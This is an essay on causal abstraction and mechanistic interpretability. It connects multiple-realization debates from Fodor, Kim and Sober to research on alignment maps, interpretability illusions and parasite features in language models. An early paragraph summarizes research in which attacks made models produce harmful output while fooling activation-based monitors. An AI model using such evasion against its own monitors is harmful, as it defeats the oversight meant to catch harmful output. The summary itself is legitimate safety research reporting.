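A short description does not make a list of realizations orderly, because it can group states that have different effects. When the objects are arbitrary numbers, infinitely many states realize "the left pair differs", and the condition "h1 and h2 are unequal" covers every such state that an input can produce. But if the right pair is at (1, 0), the network outputs "yes" when the left pair is also at (1, 0) and "no" when it is at (0.001, 0).

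The learned rotation for the trained equality network does better. It is a compact map, yet every swap had the predicted effect, which would be surprising if the states had as little in common as wampum and checks. However, the rotation specifies only where the network stores the relation, not which points in those eight dimensions count as "match". An interchange intervention doesn't need that information, because it copies a state from an input whose relation the researcher already knows. The boundary between the points that count as "match" and those that don't could still be very irregular.

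In language models, a list compiled from familiar inputs can also miss many realizers. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey and colleagues (2024) studied monitors designed to detect harmful output from a model's activations. They optimized attacks so that the model still produced the harmful output but the monitor classified its activations as harmless. They then repeatedly retrained the monitor on these attacks and attacked again, and the attacks kept succeeding for more than 70 rounds. The monitors were not abstraction maps, so this does not refute any abstraction, but it makes Fodor's demand that a bridge law cover possible cases relevant even within a single network.

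Sober answers that a list of realizations does not block reduction in principle if it is open only because nobody knows all its entries. This seems right for a network with frozen weights, where the weights, the map and the range of inputs determine which states belong on the list.

Fodor also expects high-level laws to have exceptions that the lower-level science explains. The forced state (1, 1) is such an exception, which the unrestricted map wrongly classifies as a match.

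### Finding what fills the role

Kim's own proposal is to reduce psychology separately for each type of physical structure. His later work, including *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), develops this into functional reduction, which has three steps:

1. Define the property by its causal role.
2. Find what fills that role in a given system.
3. Explain how it does so.

B1's role is to be 1 when the first two objects match and 0 when they don't, and to flip the answer when its value changes. In the hand-built network, the pair (h1, h2) fills this role, and we can see how from the weights. In the trained network, eight rotated dimensions fill it. If researchers retrained that network, they would have to search again for what fills the role, but the role's definition would stay the same.

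An abstraction map therefore resembles a functional reduction of one network at a time. For trained networks, though, the third step is usually missing, because a high IIA doesn't explain how the weights make certain dimensions fill the role.

The philosopher Ned Block has asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they play the same role. He suggests that pain itself could be the disjunction of its realizers, or that "pain" could express a useful concept that corresponds to no single property. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, agrees that Kim has found a flaw in the argument from multiple realization, but argues that much of the case against reduction survives.

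The comparison with jade is more worrying when applied across networks. The hand-built network fails on some inputs made of arbitrary numbers, while the trained network made no errors on new objects. Both networks compare pairs, but we cannot infer how one will behave on unusual inputs from the reliability of the other. Sober holds that if scientists can reduce human pain but not pain in general, reductionism is right about human pain and wrong about pain in general, and the same reasoning applies here.

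Fodor thought that a reductionist would have to say that psychology exists because our access to the brain is limited, and that if brains were on the outside, we would do neurology instead. In artificial networks, which come close to being such brains, researchers can read every activation, yet they still look for algorithms. Fodor would say they do so because algorithms group states and systems in ways that the low-level description does not. A reductionist can reply that billions of activations are too many for anyone to follow. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, finds that Fodor himself wavers over whether the autonomy of the special sciences is a matter of what we can know or of how the world is. The first reading may be enough for a single network, but the second is more plausible for generalizations that hold across many networks.

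### Backup routes within one network

A network can also compute the same result in several ways. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, recalls facts. They compared a layer's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of removing it. Some layers contributed a lot, yet removing them made little difference because later layers changed their output to compensate. This typically restored about 70 percent of the original output. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method that switches off units at random during training and would have encouraged such compensation.

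Kim allows for alternative mechanisms within one system by letting that system's bridge principle be disjunctive. An abstraction map is harder to make disjunctive here than it was for (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the backup is in a different part of the network. Researchers would have to either include the backup units in the set assigned to the variable or limit the abstraction to runs in which the main component is intact.

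The routes may also differ in how well they work. Sober makes a similar point about smoking. If cigarettes contain one of two carcinogens, the probability of cancer given smoking is an average of the probabilities for each carcinogen, weighted by how common each is:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | R1)·Pr(R1 | P) + Pr(Q | R2)·Pr(R2 | P).

Suppose a high-level model predicts the network's answer correctly 98 percent of the time when the main route is active and 60 percent of the time when the backup route is active. If one run in ten uses the backup, the model is right 94.2 percent of the time. If half the runs use it, the figure falls to 79 percent. Someone who also knows which route is active can predict the answer better than someone who knows only the high-level variable.

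None of this prevents a reduction. The weights determine what each route does, so the derivation needs a separate branch for each route. Fodor himself thinks the main point of reduction is to explain the mechanisms by which events conform to high-level laws, and that this can succeed even when the mechanisms are very different.

### Whether two networks share an interpretation

Researchers normally show that two networks run the same algorithm by finding the algorithm and a map for each network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that requires neither. They use "interpretation" for a high-level causal model that abstracts a network on some task, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition of equivalence is close to Kim's idea of identifying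 a property with the disjunction of its realizers.

Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples:

1. Make two variants of each network by changing or removing components that don't matter for the task. The variants should keep the original's interpretation.
2. Measure the distance between variants by how badly a linear transformation does at turning the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
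3. For each network, check whether one variant is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the other network.
4. Repeat this n times, count the number s of "yes" results out of 2n, and compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, siblings should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If siblings are always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

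Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six solutions, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same interpretation scored high. The four sorting methods averaged 0.43 as a group, while sorting and counting networks scored 0.01 with each other.

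Sun and Toneva then studied pre-trained language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia models use another. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, interpreting a small Pythia model would be enough to understand a much larger one.

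These results suggest that networks of very different sizes can realize an algorithm in similar ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, some reductionists now question whether multiple realization is real, and they could cite the Pythia models as realizers that have more in common than one might assume. But the samples are narrow, because Sun and Toneva built the sorting and counting networks to match hand-coded ones and made the language-model variants by altering existing models. Fodor's argument is about everything that could implement the algorithm, and neither method samples that full range. Two networks could also run the same algorithm with activations that no linear transformation relates, and the test would tend to class them as different.

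Their theory includes a measure of how varied the realizers are. The interpretive compression of an interpretation, κ (kappa), is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. Under certain assumptions, Sun and Toneva prove that

distance between interpretations ≤ κ1 + κ2 + distance between representations + error terms.

If κ1 and κ2 are large, the bound is loose even when the two networks' activations are almost identical. Similar activations are therefore weakest as evidence of a shared algorithm when the algorithm has very different realizations, the cases that worried Putnam and Fodor.

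A high score also doesn't replace a bridge law, because it doesn't specify which activations stand for which high-level values. But if a linear transformation relates two networks accurately enough, researchers could try to carry a map from one to the other and test it with swaps. If that worked across a whole family of networks, a reductionist would need only one map for the family, plus a transformation for each member.

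## Whether unrestricted maps make every abstraction claim true

A single map for a whole family of networks is useful only if maps are rare. If every network can be mapped to every algorithm, we cannot learn which algorithm a network runs by showing that a map exists. Philosophers raised this problem for ordinary physical objects long before anyone raised it for neural networks.

### Rocks and automata

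According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, early accounts of when a physical system runs a computation, including Putnam's from 1967, required little more than a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that makes the two sequences of states match. Putnam himself (1988) and John Searle (1992) later argued that this condition is far too easy to meet.

Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 20 to 23 degrees, one degree a minute, and a machine alternates between two states, On and Off. If On stands for "20 or 22 degrees" and Off for "21 or 23 degrees", the rock goes through On, Off, On, Off, just as the machine does. The same kind of mapping works for a much longer program, as long as the rock never returns to an earlier temperature.

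This mapping covers only the history that actually happened and treats each state of the machine as having no parts. David Chalmers (1996) replied by using computational models whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the components do, even in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because it has no separate parts for B1 and B2 such that changing the first would flip an answer.

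Abstraction under translation is vulnerable to triviality arguments if researchers can use any alignment map they like, even though it has the features that Chalmers wanted.

### A theorem about neural networks

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues prove that every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions. The interventions in question are interchange interventions, including those whose source run has itself undergone an intervention. The assumptions are:

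1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with at least one unit per variable, in a suitable order, and a spare unit in every layer.
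5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption excludes some networks, including the hand-built one, whose first layer produces the same activations for the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a Transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability one, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained equality network with each of ten random seeds and never found two inputs with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice.

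### Why a free choice of map is enough

A network that represents each of the sixteen inputs made of 0s and 1s differently illustrates the idea of the proof. Each input can be numbered by reading it as binary, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and 1, 0, 0, 0 is 8. An alignment map can then re-describe a layer with three coordinates, one for B1, one for B2 and a spare, and put the number of the whole input in each. Input 13 produces (13, 13, 13), and input 8 produces (8, 8, 8). The first coordinate is enough to work out B1. If it is 13, the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, whose left pair matches, so B1 is 1. The coordinate carries far more information than B1, but the definition allows this.

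Swapping B1, with 13 as the base and 8 as the source, gives (8, 13, 13), which no input produces. Before the run can continue, the map has to translate this state back into activations, and whoever builds the map can choose which ones. The 8 means that B1 is 0, and the 13 means that B2 is 0, so the circuit's answer is "yes". The builder therefore picks some unused activations that make the rest of the network answer "yes". The third assumption ensures that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many of them because a small enough change to the activations doesn't change the answer. The builder therefore never has to use the same ones twice, and the map stays invertible.

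The program that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth needs only one change. For this program, the 8 means that the first comparison finds a difference and the 13 means that the second finds a match, so the answer should be "no". The builder keeps the same coordinates and lets (8, 13, 13) stand for activations that lead to "no".

The two claims of implementation don't contradict each other, because the same swap is a different physical operation on the network under each map. But neither claim reveals much about the network, because the builder worked out each algorithm's answer in advance and wrote it into the map.

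The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, so no layer may lose information. It also needs more numbers than there are inputs, and there are enough real numbers when the inputs are countable.

### Maps that researchers can learn

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. A reversible network is an invertible non-linear function, and adding layers or units can make it more powerful. They scored each map on swaps held out from its training.

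On the equality task, linear maps reproduced the earlier finding that the pair relations are easiest to locate in the first layer, with much lower scores in the third. Non-linear maps scored close to perfect in every layer, so that finding depends on restricting the maps. Non-linear maps also scored over 80 percent in the best of five runs on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had been unable to beat chance on small untrained networks using rotations.

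The researchers then tested Pythia language models on completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their high-level model uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. They also aligned it with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task, though less accurately than before training. These cases violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not predict the alignments.

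How complex the map had to be depended on how far the model had been trained. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

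The version of the equality algorithm that stores the identity of the first object scored near 50 percent with every map tried. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small. With 1.28 million training swaps, it could not get above 55 percent even on those swaps, but with only 1,000 it fitted more than 99 percent of them. The network under study gives different inputs different states, but the differences can be very small. In its first layer, the closest states that agree on both pair relations are about twenty times closer together than the closest states that don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments to show that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the required maps. That fits the results for this algorithm but not for the others, for which the same kind of map scored almost perfectly.

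In the most damaging experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose which algorithm each network would learn. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm checks "left and middle" and "middle and right", then combines the results with "or". Another checks "middle" and "left or right", then combines the results with "and". The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to use the second algorithm in the same layer. Linear maps gave perfect scores for the algorithm each network had learned, and about 0.75 and 0.65 for the other algorithm. Non-linear maps almost erased the difference in the first network and gave both algorithms perfect scores in the second.

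### Overfitting and new names

Sutter and colleagues concede that their theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. They call the map in the proof a form of extreme overfitting.

In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in the sentences used to train the map. When the researchers used separate sets of names for training and testing, even their complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The untrained model's map seems to have relied on particular names, while the trained model's map seems to have captured something that applies to names in general.

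Testing on new objects is a useful control, but it doesn't remove the whole problem. The objects in the equality and three-pair tasks are random lists of numbers, so practically every test already uses new ones. Non-linear maps still scored well on an untrained network and did not distinguish between the two trained algorithms.

### The circuit M*

Simple maps can cause trouble too, not only the enormous lookup tables in the proof. The map B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2) is enough for the circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard call M*, which stores only the left pair's relation and the final answer. In M*, D2 computes the answer from the four inputs, and C copies it. Nothing depends on D1, so changing D1 alone never changes the answer, whereas changing B1 in the pair-comparing circuit always flips it.

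On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, D1 and D2 are both 0, and the answer is "no". Holding B1 at 1 in the pair-comparing circuit changes the answer to "yes". The matching operation on M* holds D1 at 1 and also replaces D2's function with XNOR(A3, A4), which gives 1. The answer changes because the experimenter rewrote D2, and the change to D1 contributes nothing.

A rotation also changes several stored numbers at once, so doing that can't alone be the translation's flaw. In the "p and q" network, changing p from 0 to 1 adds 0.94 to H1 and 0.34 to H2, whatever q is. In M*, changing B1 from 0 to 1 raises D2 from 0 to 1 if the right pair matches and lowers it from 1 to 0 if it doesn't. Because the correct change depends on the right pair, the translation itself carries out the final comparison, which C performs in the pair-comparing circuit.

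Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that what represents "the left pair matches" in M* cannot be just a set of the circuit's states. They locate it in the operation that sets B1. D1 carries the information, but M* never uses it, and they count something as a representation only if it both carries the information and is used.

### Accepting that implementation is cheap

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept all such maps as implementations and set further requirements only for explanations. They compare the theorem with older results on "internal model principles", according to which an agent that behaves in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure. Researchers often present those results as good news, and one could likewise read the proof as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm for its task.

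Someone following the recipe can control the network's answer, but the recipe adds little to that control. They work out what the algorithm would answer and then find activations that make the network give that answer. Anyone who can find such activations can already control the answer without the algorithm.

For the reductionist, the theorem means that a network and a suitable map entail any algorithm. These derivations are all valid, but some are more informative than others. In the six-step deduction for the hand-built network, the map only records whether two units are equal, and the weights determine the answer. When the map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, the deduction only recovers what was already in the map.

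Unrestricted maps are a bigger problem for the vindication view, because rival algorithms would all satisfy the part of conditional irrelevance that every exact abstraction guarantees. A realist who thinks the network contains one explanation cannot accept all of these algorithms, and needs a further reason to choose among them.

The license view is consistent with the theorem. For the untrained Pythia model, the abstraction claim licenses inferences only about the names used to train the map.

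### Allowing only linear maps

The most common restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as lines and planes. If the hypothesis is true, researchers lose nothing by using only linear maps, and the theorem no longer applies.

The restriction excludes the translation of M*. Suppose D1 and D2 are two numbers in one layer, and the answer is "yes" when D2 is above 0.5. If a linear map gave B1 one coordinate and B2 another, D2 would be the sum of a contribution from the left pair and one from the right pair. XNOR requires this sum to exceed 0.5 when both pairs match and when neither does, but not in the two mixed cases. This is impossible because D2's values in the first two cases have the same total as its values in the mixed cases. A linear map therefore cannot perform the comparison,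 so if the circuit passes the test, the network must perform it. The three-pair experiment shows the same advantage of the restriction in trained networks.

But linear maps can't establish the hypothesis that justifies using them. Sutter and colleagues admit that the Pythia results incline them toward it, since linear scores follow the model's accuracy, but they can't turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task. Networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no general reason to expect them to encode all their information linearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) also reports that even some linear maps imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features.

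A reductionist can adopt the restriction to linear maps as an extra premise, though it doesn't follow from the network's equations. Someone who wants to vindicate the circuit can point out that the next layer can readily use what a linear map finds. For a pragmatist, it is enough that linear maps have worked for the purpose at hand. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

### Requiring natural vehicles

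Another reply is to require that a variable correspond to something natural in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two ways of doing this, both of which need more than interventionism. One appeals to a metaphysical notion of naturalness, and the other to a theory of what internal states represent that doesn't rest on their causal role alone.

The requirement does address a gap in the definition. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exactness alone does not specify where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. Constructive abstraction specifies the location, but after an unrestricted translation, that location can be an artifact of the map.

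This is the reply the realist needs most, because it would separate the network's own algorithm from all the others, but it is also the least developed. Requiring each variable to be a group of units is too strict, because it would rule out harmless rotations. Requiring the map to work on new inputs is easier to test and explains what went wrong with the untrained Pythia model. But this makes naturalness depend on how well predictions hold up, which a pragmatist can accept without believing in natural vehicles. The reductionist doesn't need maps to be natural, since an unnatural map doesn't make a deduction less valid.

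### Penalizing complexity

One could also allow non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers who used probes debated the same choice, since a simple probe may miss information in the network and a powerful one may memorize the answers. Sutter and colleagues list several proposals from that debate: controlling for how much a probe can memorize, reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and choosing the probe that gives the shortest description of the data. They consider the debate unresolved.

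A rough measure of complexity is enough for the lookup tables in the proof, because such a map has to specify a result for every combination of inputs that a swap can produce, which makes it no shorter than a list of the results. Maps of intermediate complexity are harder to judge. Nobody has a principled rule for how many extra layers in a map cancel out a ten-point gain in IIA, and the count of layers depends on the kind of map. Sun and Toneva avoid part of the problem by defining a representation in terms of linear maps that cannot amplify their input activations, but the definition of abstraction does not require this choice either.

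A comparison with untrained networks needs fewer assumptions. If an algorithm requires an eight-layer map before training and only a one-layer map afterward, training has made the algorithm easier to find in the network. A realist can cite this as evidence that the network has acquired the relevant structure, though if two rival algorithms both became easier to find, the evidence would support them equally. For the reductionist, the penalty on complex maps ranks derivations by how much the map contributes to them. The pragmatist has the simplest reason to adopt such a penalty, because a complex map is harder to learn and more likely to fail on the next set of names.

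## Whether restricted maps find what the network uses

Rotations are among the simplest alignment maps, and unlike the translation of M*, they cannot perform a comparison that the network doesn't perform. But a rotation can select any direction in a layer, and swapping values along that direction may put the network in a state that no input produces. The swap can then produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

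### Dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y:

- h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
- y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The signal passes through h3. The unit h1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but stays at 0 for every input. Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. Because h1 differs between the two inputs, the swap also changes h2, which affects the output. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h3.

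Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to pick the other name. The MLP of layer 8, a block of 3,072 hidden units, lies between these two groups of heads, but the earlier study attributed no significant role to it. DAS, the rotation search, still found a direction there that seemed to hold the position. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

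| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

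In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap creates a variable rather than locating one the network already uses. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the inputs determine how a network's activations vary, and that nothing requires this variation to avoid directions the next layer ignores. They also regard 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that several components send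 the same signal, so three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the model's prediction.

Wu and colleagues also apply the test to h3, the unit that nobody disputes. They report that without its disconnected part, only 20 percent of the effect remains, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. They get these figures because they leave the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, makes the hidden units (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5. But the disputed direction also passes this corrected test, because it has the same remainder as h3. The test therefore cannot distinguish h3 from the supposed illusion in this network.

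There may be nothing to distinguish. Makelov and colleagues point out that a rotation of the hidden layer gives the disputed direction the role of h3 and turns the other two directions into a disconnected one and a dormant one. Wu and colleagues compare this to a network that computes x − x + x, which one can describe as copying x in two different ways. In GPT-2, however, a similar re-description would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that every such MLP contains two representations of a feature that happen to cancel out. (Geiger later became an author of the conference version of their paper, so he has signed both sides of the dispute.)

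Using a dormant direction is a legitimate way to control the network, but it is poor evidence about how the network reaches its ordinary answers. *Parasite Features* summarizes a related distinction from Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025), who use "divergent representations" for directions that are inactive in normal runs and become active under an intervention. The divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, as with raising h1 to 3, and pernicious if it activates a hidden route, as with raising h2 to 2.

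### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations a network can have when researchers match each high-level variable to a group of whole units, without rotations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 159 alignments with perfect IIA for just two candidate algorithms, including some for each.

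They also worked in the other direction, starting from the network and deleting parts of it in every possible way. They found 85 subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labeled the units in each subnetwork as logic gates, in every way consistent with the activations. This produced an average of 535.8 labelings per subnetwork, or more than 45,000 in total.

The larger number is less worrying for causal abstraction. A part that can compute XOR alone may have little influence when the whole network is running, and the labels only had to fit the activations and were not tested with swaps. The 159 alignments did pass intervention tests, but some of them may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, yet a network can compute a value in one layer and pass it on to the next, in which case both locations are right. Two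 different algorithms are harder to reconcile.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of labelings from 38 to 910,000. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one alignment. But training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks and do many more things, so their size would tend to increase the number of explanations and their range of tasks would tend to reduce it.

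The only evidence from a bigger network concerns the deletion method. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 units, followed by much smaller ones, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. In just its last few layers, they found 3,209 parts that were each sufficient. They accept that toy networks may be misleading, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears in large models has to show why. That is fair, but their experiments don't show that rival algorithms with perfect IIA are common in language models.

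### How a linear map can join unrelated directions

Even a unique alignment could be spurious. *Parasite Features* introduces the problem with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping gender changes "is" to "are".

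If the alignment map is linear and we swap one coordinate, the result is

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w,

where r is the direction the map reads from, w is the direction it writes to, and the product in brackets measures how far the two states differ along r. For a rotation, r and w are the same direction. Other invertible linear maps only need r · w = 1, so they can read gender and write verb number too. A parasite feature is a variable that a map produces by joining two causally unrelated directions in this way.

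The theorem in the paper gives conditions under which such a map exists for a feature with two values:

- Discrimination: along one direction, the inputs with the feature lie above d and those without it lie below −d.
- Steering: along another direction, moving the state above t produces one output behavior and moving it below −t produces the other.
- Separation: g/s > (m + t)/2d. Here s is the largest spread within either group along the first direction, m is the largest ordinary value (ignoring sign) along the second, and g is the smallest distance from an ordinary value to a steering threshold.

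For example, let d = 5, s = 0.2, t = 2, m = 1 and g = 1, with the two directions at right angles. A swap between groups moves at least 10 along the first direction, and a swap within a group moves at most 0.2. The map can multiply these distances by any factor between 0.3 and 5 as it writes them to the steering direction. Swaps between groups then always cross the threshold, and swaps within a group never do.

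None of these conditions requires the network itself to connect the two directions. The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answer when nobody intervenes, though the theorem doesn't list this assumption. If the network's answer were wrong, a swap within a group would preserve the wrong answer.

A second theorem covers rotations. Its conditions are stricter, including that d must be greater than m + t, because a rotation cannot amplify the difference between groups. Restricting researchers to rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

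### Gender, verbs and carried digits

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated a whole layer and then applied an invertible linear function to two of the new coordinates. The researchers then swapped one of the two.

They first tested a deliberately absurd algorithm on Pythia-1b, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Swapping the learned coordinate shifted the model's odds of producing a singular rather than a plural verb on new sentences, most strongly in layer 4. Plain rotations had a weaker effect in Pythia-1b, but in GPT2-medium they did about as well as the more flexible maps, and the best one multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12. The researchers leave open whether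 rotations find parasite features in GPT2-medium.

This case does not pass an abstraction test. If "the woman" is both base and source, the swap changes nothing, so the model still prefers "is", whereas the algorithm predicts "are". The case shows that a map can gain control by linking unrelated directions, but anyone who also checked the model's answers without interventions would reject the algorithm.

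The other case is more troubling because the algorithm is plausible and the model gets the answers right. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store a variable for whether to carry a one, as an interpretability benchmark had proposed. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, for example, swapping in the source's value for this variable should remove the carried one and change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find the variable, but the more flexible maps succeeded, with the best result in layer 20.

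The researchers give three reasons to think that this variable is a parasite feature. One comes from a geometric test in which they took the two coordinates from the linear step, moved test prompts to points all over that plane, and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where the output stayed the same. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by ten were on either side, along a line perpendicular to the line between the groups. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

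They also removed both dimensions from the layer, which lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1 percent to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs of dimensions gave an average of 99.12 percent over ten trials, with a reported spread of 0.13. The learned dimensions therefore mattered slightly more than random ones, but far less than one would expect if Llama needed them for carrying. They add that language models can compensate for missing components, as in the Hydra effect, so a small drop is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model doesn't use the dimensions.

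The last reason is the most persuasive. Similar maps trained to make the carry change the answer by some other number, from 1 to 9, all reached at least 96.6 percent accuracy. Since the search succeeds even for algorithms that are certainly wrong, such as adding seven for a carry, its success for the right number is little evidence that Llama uses the variable the search found.

Llama may still have a carry variable. The model must handle carrying somehow, and the researchers note that it could represent the carry non-linearly. There is also no precise definition of "causally unrelated" to settle hard cases. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but carrying and adding ten are closely related in arithmetic, so the conclusion about Llama depends on the experiments.

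The test that Makelov and colleagues used could miss a parasite feature. It checks whether later layers ignore part of the direction, but a parasite feature can draw on information that the model uses for something else. The steering direction may also be active on other inputs, so the swap can leave the network in a fairly normal state.

### Blocks that keep their meaning

If linearity is the wrong restriction, one could instead limit which parts of a representation a map may mix. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* examines this for representations made of blocks, groups of coordinates that each hold one factor. Some learning methods can recover the blocks under suitable assumptions, but the order of the blocks and the coordinates inside them remain arbitrary. This property is called block identifiability.

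Suppose researchers re-describe each block with any invertible function and then reorder the coordinates. The paper proves that every exact constructive abstraction with one high-level variable per block survives this change, as long as they update the map to match. Any other re-description breaks at least one of these abstractions, though a particular one may survive.

Suppose a map mixes blocks x1 and x2, which take values 0 or 1, by replacing them with y1 = XOR(x1, x2) and y2 = x2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1 instead of fixing y1 to a constant. The abstraction is still exact, but neither new coordinate holds x1.

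By this criterion, a non-linear map within one block is safe, but a rotation that mixes two blocks may not be. If gender and verb number each have their own block, the parasite map for gender mixes the two blocks. But the theorem assumes the blocks are given, so it can't help a researcher who hasn't yet located them.

The paper's experiment transferred interventions between autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The researchers trained one reference model and ten others, and kept only the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well enough. When they changed one factor in the reference model and transferred the edit, the error was at most 0.012 in all four, compared with about 0.007 in the reference model. The conditions were favorable, because the autoencoders' design matched the way the researchers had generated the data, and the researchers used labeled examples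 to identify which block held which factor.

### What further tests would have to show

To test whether the carry variable in Llama is necessary, researchers would remove it and check whether later layers compensate. The test would vindicate the variable if removing it spoiled sums that involve a carry and left the others intact. The reductionist doesn't need this result, because a deduction can be valid even if the network has another route to the same answer. On the license view, whether the result is needed depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who plans to delete a capability has to know whether the variable is necessary, but someone who only wants to change the tens digit does not.

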